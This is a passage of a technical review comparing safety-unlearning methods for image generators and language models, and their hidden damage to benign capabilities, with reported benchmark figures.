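The repair is much less complete on Stable Diffusion v2.1. SAGE lowers TIFA by 3.4 points there, from 79.1 to 75.7, compared with only 0.9 points on v1.4. Food again has one of the largest losses, at 6.5 points. The average attack success rate is 12.2 percent, and almost a third of the Ring-A-Bell attacks succeed.

Yousaf and colleagues compare these results with AlignGuard, which has nearly the same TIFA score (75.9) but lets through 36.5 percent of attacks. SAGE is therefore the safer of the two. However, the comparison is weak evidence of what the new loss terms contribute, because the paper gives no results for DES on v2.1, and the terms may have prevented a larger loss there or had no effect.

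SAGE's advantage over DES also shrinks when training covers more kinds of harm. Yousaf and colleagues added 8,931 pairs of prompts about violence and illegal acts and tested the result on v1.5. The average attack success rate over six categories, including hate and self-harm, was 1.4 percent for SAGE, 2.2 percent for DES and 30.1 percent for the original model. But CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.9 with SAGE and to 24.7 with DES. Even SAGE's loss of 1.6 points is larger than the loss DES causes when it removes only nudity, which is already substantial when measured with TIFA. The concept directions in this experiment include "politics", so it would make sense to check harmless political prompts for damage, but the paper reports no structured test of this version.

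According to Yousaf and colleagues, SAGE's two main limits are that it applies only to methods that change text embeddings and that developers have to specify each harmful concept in advance. They also warn that suppressing one harmful category may amplify another.

### Other attempts to preserve structure

No independent replication of SAGE seems to have appeared by early October 2026. *Stake the Points* (2026), which predates SAGE by about four months, supports the general idea on a different task, instance unlearning, in which a model has to forget particular examples. It describes retained examples losing their relations to one another during unlearning, as when the embedding of a monkey drifts toward that of a grape and away from that of a banana. Its remedy also aligns the structure of the retained examples before and after training.

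*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) had already argued for "respecting the geometry of pretrained representations", so its method moves unsafe prompts only to nearby safe ones. The method improved CLIP's accuracy at classifying images by up to 8.0 percent over earlier methods, but it has one of the two lowest TIFA scores in the later re-test. Moving unsafe prompts only a short distance evidently does not guarantee that benign prompts keep their relations.

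The closest competitor since July, *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), takes the opposite approach and keeps a purely point-wise benign loss. It trains the text encoder on 250 prompt pairs such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from each token's vector which kind of prompt it came from, and the encoder is trained to make that impossible. A cosine loss keeps every token vector in the safe prompt close to its original. This protects the individual word vectors that the denoising network receives, as well as harmless prompts about people, which many lists of benign prompts leave out.

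In the same test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, TEA lets through 1.14 percent of attacks and DES 1.18 percent. TEA's CLIPScore is 30.72, against 30.48 for DES and 31.45 for the original model. TEA therefore recovers about a quarter of the CLIPScore that DES loses, while SAGE recovered 90 percent of DES's loss in its own paper. The two papers use different CLIPScore scales and different prompts, so this is only a rough indication that SAGE preserves more. Farashah and colleagues compare TEA with ten other methods, but not SAGE, and they report neither TIFA nor GenEval for nudity removal.

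They also test for collapse with a simple classifier. After training, it can still separate prompts about nudity from everyday captions almost perfectly, which they take as evidence against a general collapse. But the everyday captions could crowd together considerably and still be easy to separate from prompts about nudity, so the spread ratio and neighbour overlap would be better checks.

Other recent methods use similar language for different constraints. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, call their method "geometry-guided", but they leave the text encoder alone and add small trainable layers to the denoising network. They find the main directions in which the network's features vary for prompts about the target, then penalise the share of any change that falls outside those directions:

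$$L_{\text{sub}}=\frac{\lVert\Delta h^{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the change in a layer's features and $\Delta h^{\perp}$ is the part of that change outside the target's directions. The full loss averages this ratio over the chosen layers. It limits the directions in which features can change, but it does not compare benign prompts with each other. Features common to clothed and naked people could lie within the target's directions, in which case the ratio would not protect them.

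*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) focuses on protecting concepts close to the target, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama. In each cross-attention layer, it limits how far the target can move, based on the target's original similarity to a generic replacement concept. This preserves information about the relation between the target and its replacement. The nearby concepts are absent from training, so their protection depends on how well the limit generalises.

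There may also be a limit to what any of these methods can achieve. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* proves, under its assumptions, that robustly removing a concept must also shift the internal activations of concepts entangled with it. The result covers any unlearning mechanism that shifts the target's activations, whichever part of the model it changes. SAGE's near-complete recovery on TIFA is consistent with this, because most of TIFA's prompts have little to do with nudity. Neutral prompts about people would be a harder test, but Yousaf and colleagues report no separate results for them.

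## Whether language models show the same hidden damage

Developers also use safety unlearning on language models, usually to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of such knowledge and a method for removing it, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU's loss for benign text has much the same form as the one in DES.

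### How RMU works

A language model has no separate text encoder. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for it, called an activation. RMU alters the activations at one layer, $\ell$, which is the seventh in a model called Zephyr-7B. The forget loss pushes the activation of every token in hazardous text toward the same random vector:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Bigl[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

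Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ in the model being trained, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text, $u$ is a fixed random vector of length 1, and $c$ sets the length of the target. Li and colleagues found that long activations are hard for later layers to process. The retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to those of the frozen original, $M_0$:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Bigl[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_0(t)\rVert^2\Bigr],\qquad L=L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

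This is a point-wise constraint because it never compares two benign texts. It penalises changes in vector length, which the cosine loss in DES does not, but both barely penalise a vector's first small movement.

RMU trains only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. The later layers therefore receive altered vectors, as the frozen denoising network does in DES.

The ordinary text comes from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also gathered harmless biology papers and programming texts, but RMU worked better with benign text unlike the hazardous text, because closely related text risked reteaching the model the hazardous material. For a similar reason, AdvUnlearn's developers removed prompts related to the target from their list.

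### What RMU damages

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly before and after RMU. The first row covers hazardous knowledge, and the rest come from MMLU, a general exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
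| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

On two of the three models, the virology score falls to the level of guessing while the overall score drops by 2 points or less. The loss is hard to see in the average because MMLU has only 166 questions on virology and 100 on computer security. Zephyr's losses in these two subjects lower its overall score by less than half a point.

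Li and colleagues report these losses and say that RMU "unlearns too much". They found similar losses when they used RMU to remove harmless subjects. Removing international and professional law from Zephyr lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3 to 37.0. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score by only 5.4 points, and removing economics lowered the econometrics score by 4.4.

Virology shares much of its content with the target, and the retain set was deliberately unlike the target. These two facts are enough to explain the losses, without assuming that relations between benign texts were left unconstrained. The losses are more like the damage to "person" after nudity removal, where the lists of protected prompts had similar gaps, than the contraction in DES.

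### Searching for questions that fail

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for failures that standard benchmarks miss. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that cannot be answered from the forgotten data, and that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

Ko and colleagues generated two sets of questions. For the "adjacent" set, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forgotten data. If the data described mixing dangerous substances, for example, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. For the "latent" set, they trained another language model with reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only the questions that earned the maximum reward. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that overlapped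 with the forgotten data.

A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The last two columns of the table below show how often the unlearned model got a 1, which usually meant an incomplete or nonsensical answer. The original models got a 1 on none of the adjacent questions and on at most 1 percent of the latent ones. MT-Bench is a standard test of written answers, also scored by a judge model.

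| Method | Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Adjacent failures (%) | Latent failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | Mistral-7B | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| GAKL | Mistral-7B | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| NPOGD | Mistral-7B | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 45.7 | 98.7 |

The latent rates show that there are questions on which unlearned models fail, but not that users would often ask them. RMU's 98.7 percent is 74 of 75 questions, all of which the search had kept because the model failed on them. The adjacent rates are more informative about everyday failure, because the model that wrote those questions had no feedback from the unlearned one. RMU failed on 48 of the 105 adjacent questions.

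The standard tests caught some of the damage. LLMU lost almost a quarter of its MT-Bench score, which should have alarmed any developer who ran that test. RMU is a better example of hidden damage, since it lost only 4 percent on MT-Bench. MMLU misses such damage partly because the usual scoring compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a model can choose the right letter even if it would write nonsense when asked to explain the answer. Ko and colleagues found that the RMU model could not answer coherently when asked how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

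They also tried to repair LLMU by training it on the questions it had failed. One version eliminated the adjacent failures, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10 percent of the test prompts, and a new search found more failures. Another version left fewer new failures but brought back 90 percent of the harmful answers.

Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning was no more reliable. Over three rounds, the failure rate on adjacent questions went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6. The retain set in each round included 100 of the 161 adjacent questions, so in the second round the model must have failed on at least 44 questions it had just been trained to keep. Enlarging the retain set evidently doesn't guarantee protection, even for the questions in it.

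### How far the damage spreads

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how damage changes with distance from the target. They started from 584 topics in WMDP's biosecurity questions and used a separate embedding model to rank the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted facts from the articles and turned them into 352,961 multiple-choice questions. For influenza B, the nearest articles are about other influenza viruses, those a few hundred places down the ranking cover general biomedical topics, and the farthest are unrelated.

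All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct lost the most accuracy near the unlearning target. For most, accuracy recovered with distance from it, but GradDiff and TAR had steep losses at every distance. Earlier work had reported only minimal losses on MMLU for the same methods.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. Their tests of ELM on four model families support this conclusion, but they tested RMU on only two.

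The correct answers are unevenly spread across the four letters, which could affect the comparison. The answer is C for 44.1 percent of the questions and A or D for only 18.3 percent. A broken model that always chose C would therefore score 44.1 percent instead of the 25 percent expected from guessing, and its loss would look smaller than it was. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance cancels out because every model answers the same questions, but this holds only if unlearning doesn't change how often a model picks each letter.

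These results show where the damage occurs but not why. The distances come from an embedding model that did not undergo unlearning, so they cannot show whether the relations inside the unlearned model changed.

An earlier study, *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), found much less damage when it tested a method called Safe Unlearning on 100 harmless questions related to the removed knowledge. Llama-3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 percent of them, and Mistral-v0.3 to 99 percent, so unlearning doesn't always cause high failure rates. Stricter scoring by Ko and colleagues can't explain the gap, because they counted an answer as a failure only if it received the lowest possible score. The methods and questions differed, and no one seems to have run both sets of questions on the same unlearned models.

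### Refusal is a separate failure

A model can also fail a harmless request by declining it when it could still answer, which is called over-refusal. With a knowledge hole, the model tries to answer and fails. Rinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish refusal training, which teaches a model to avoid certain outputs but leaves the ability to produce them intact, from unlearning, which is meant to remove that ability.

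A single quality score can confuse refusals with poor answers, since a judge may give a polite refusal the same low mark as nonsense. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures refusal rate and answer quality separately. It builds harmless tasks around patterns from the forgotten answers, such as step-by-step instructions. These tasks could show whether a model has come to reject a style of answer rather than a dangerous subject.

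The drop in virology score after RMU is unlikely to be over-refusal, because the MMLU scoring always takes one of the four letters as the answer. But the model may still have the knowledge. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on hazardous cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered.

### What happens to the internal representations

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared activations before and after unlearning. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, which hold the two models' activations for the same inputs. Each row is one input, and the average row has been subtracted:

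$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals a sum over every pair of inputs, where each term is the pair's inner product in one model times its inner product in the other. CKA is therefore a relational measure, and a value of 1 means the pattern of similarities has not changed. But CKA would also be 1 if all the activations contracted evenly around their average, so it can't detect this kind of contraction, which the spread ratio measures.

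Xu and colleagues also measured how far the activations drifted, averaged over all layers, in the plane of the original model's first two principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 successive requests to unlearn data by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. Relearning means brief fine-tuning on the forgotten data. The original model's accuracy on the retained data was 65.5 percent.

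| Learning rate | Retained accuracy after unlearning (%) | Drift on retained data | Retained accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 14.4 | 6.85 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 6.2 | 8.79 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 121.45 | 1.8 |

Benign accuracy collapsed in all three cases, but the drift was large only in the last. Drift therefore predicted whether the model could recover but not whether its accuracy would collapse. Xu and colleagues explain that small changes near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal features intact. But because the drift measure tracks the overall movement of the activations, it can't rule out changes in how benign inputs relate to each other.

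Two studies from 2026 also found that unlearning mainly changes the last layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations by cosine similarity and principal components, but its component analysis used only questions about the forgotten data. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) calculated CKA for harmful and safe inputs in models that take both text and images. In LLaVA, one of these models, training on harmful text cut the success rate of attacks through images from 86 to 1 percent, although CKA for the visual inputs was still 0.95. Behaviour can therefore change greatly while this measure of relations barely changes.

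None of the three studies tested whether the model then made errors on the benign inputs whose relations had changed most, though Yousaf and colleagues did compare embedding geometry with image quality by category.

### Geometric protection without a relational loss

Several newer methods protect benign text geometrically. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they contain, even though harmful and benign knowledge can overlap, and proposes disturbing them more selectively.

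*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) restricts what the trained update can respond to. It finds the main directions $U$ of the activations for retained text and splits every activation $h$ entering a layer into two parts:

$$h=Ph+(I-P)h,\qquad P=UU^{\top}$$

The update acts only on the second part. If a benign text's activations lay entirely within the protected directions, the second part would be zero and the update would not change that layer's output for the text. The layer would then preserve the similarities between such texts, even though no loss term compares them. Real activations also have components outside these directions, which the method doesn't protect.

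*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) instead restricts each training step to directions that leave the retain loss unchanged, at least for small steps. If the retain loss is point-wise, the method protects only what that loss measures.

No known study adds a term for spread or neighbour similarity when unlearning a language model. RMU and DES use the same form of benign loss, but whether that form causes the damage in language models is untested.
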